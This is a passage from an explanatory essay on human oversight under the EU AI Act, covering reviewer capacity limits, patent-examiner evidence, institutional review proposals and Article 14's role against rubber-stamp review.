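Suppose a recruitment team could handle 50% more applications than it receives now, and applications grow by 30% a year. The team reaches its limit after about a year and a half. Doubling the staff gains another 2.6 years, but each further 2.6 years requires doubling the staff again. Halving the growth rate instead would delay the limit to 2.9 years from now, which helps less in this example but doesn't require a larger team. Naito therefore proposes capping how much material reviewers accept.

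The model is theoretical, and Naito describes its capacity limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis. It also applies only where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check can settle whether an output is correct, a person or organisation is accountable, and anyone can submit material. Hiring may meet these conditions, since anyone can apply and AI makes applications easy to write. The purchasing agent doesn't, because the firm can ask it for fewer reports. Naito also cites evidence from patent offices that supports the broader concern about time. Examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

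*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours the researcher Ben Green's proposal that institutions should have to justify and evaluate a system, and submit it to democratic review and approval, instead of relying on individual reviewers. The Act has a partial equivalent in its requirement that public bodies and lenders assess how certain high-risk systems would affect people's fundamental rights before using them. A private employer with a ranking tool generally doesn't have to make this assessment.

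The Act doesn't rely on reviewers alone, which is the best reply to the critics. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to reduce risks, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, which cover data quality, accuracy, testing and risk management. A recruiter who misses some errors can still notice an absurd ranking, stop the tool and hear an applicant's appeal, which nobody would have the authority to do without oversight.

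This is a good answer to the claim that the law expects people to catch everything. It is less convincing on review that happens in name only, because the Act sets no minimum reading time or required catch rate, and a regulator may see only a log of approvals. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. Those guidelines could fix this by stating how much time and what records "necessary support" includes.
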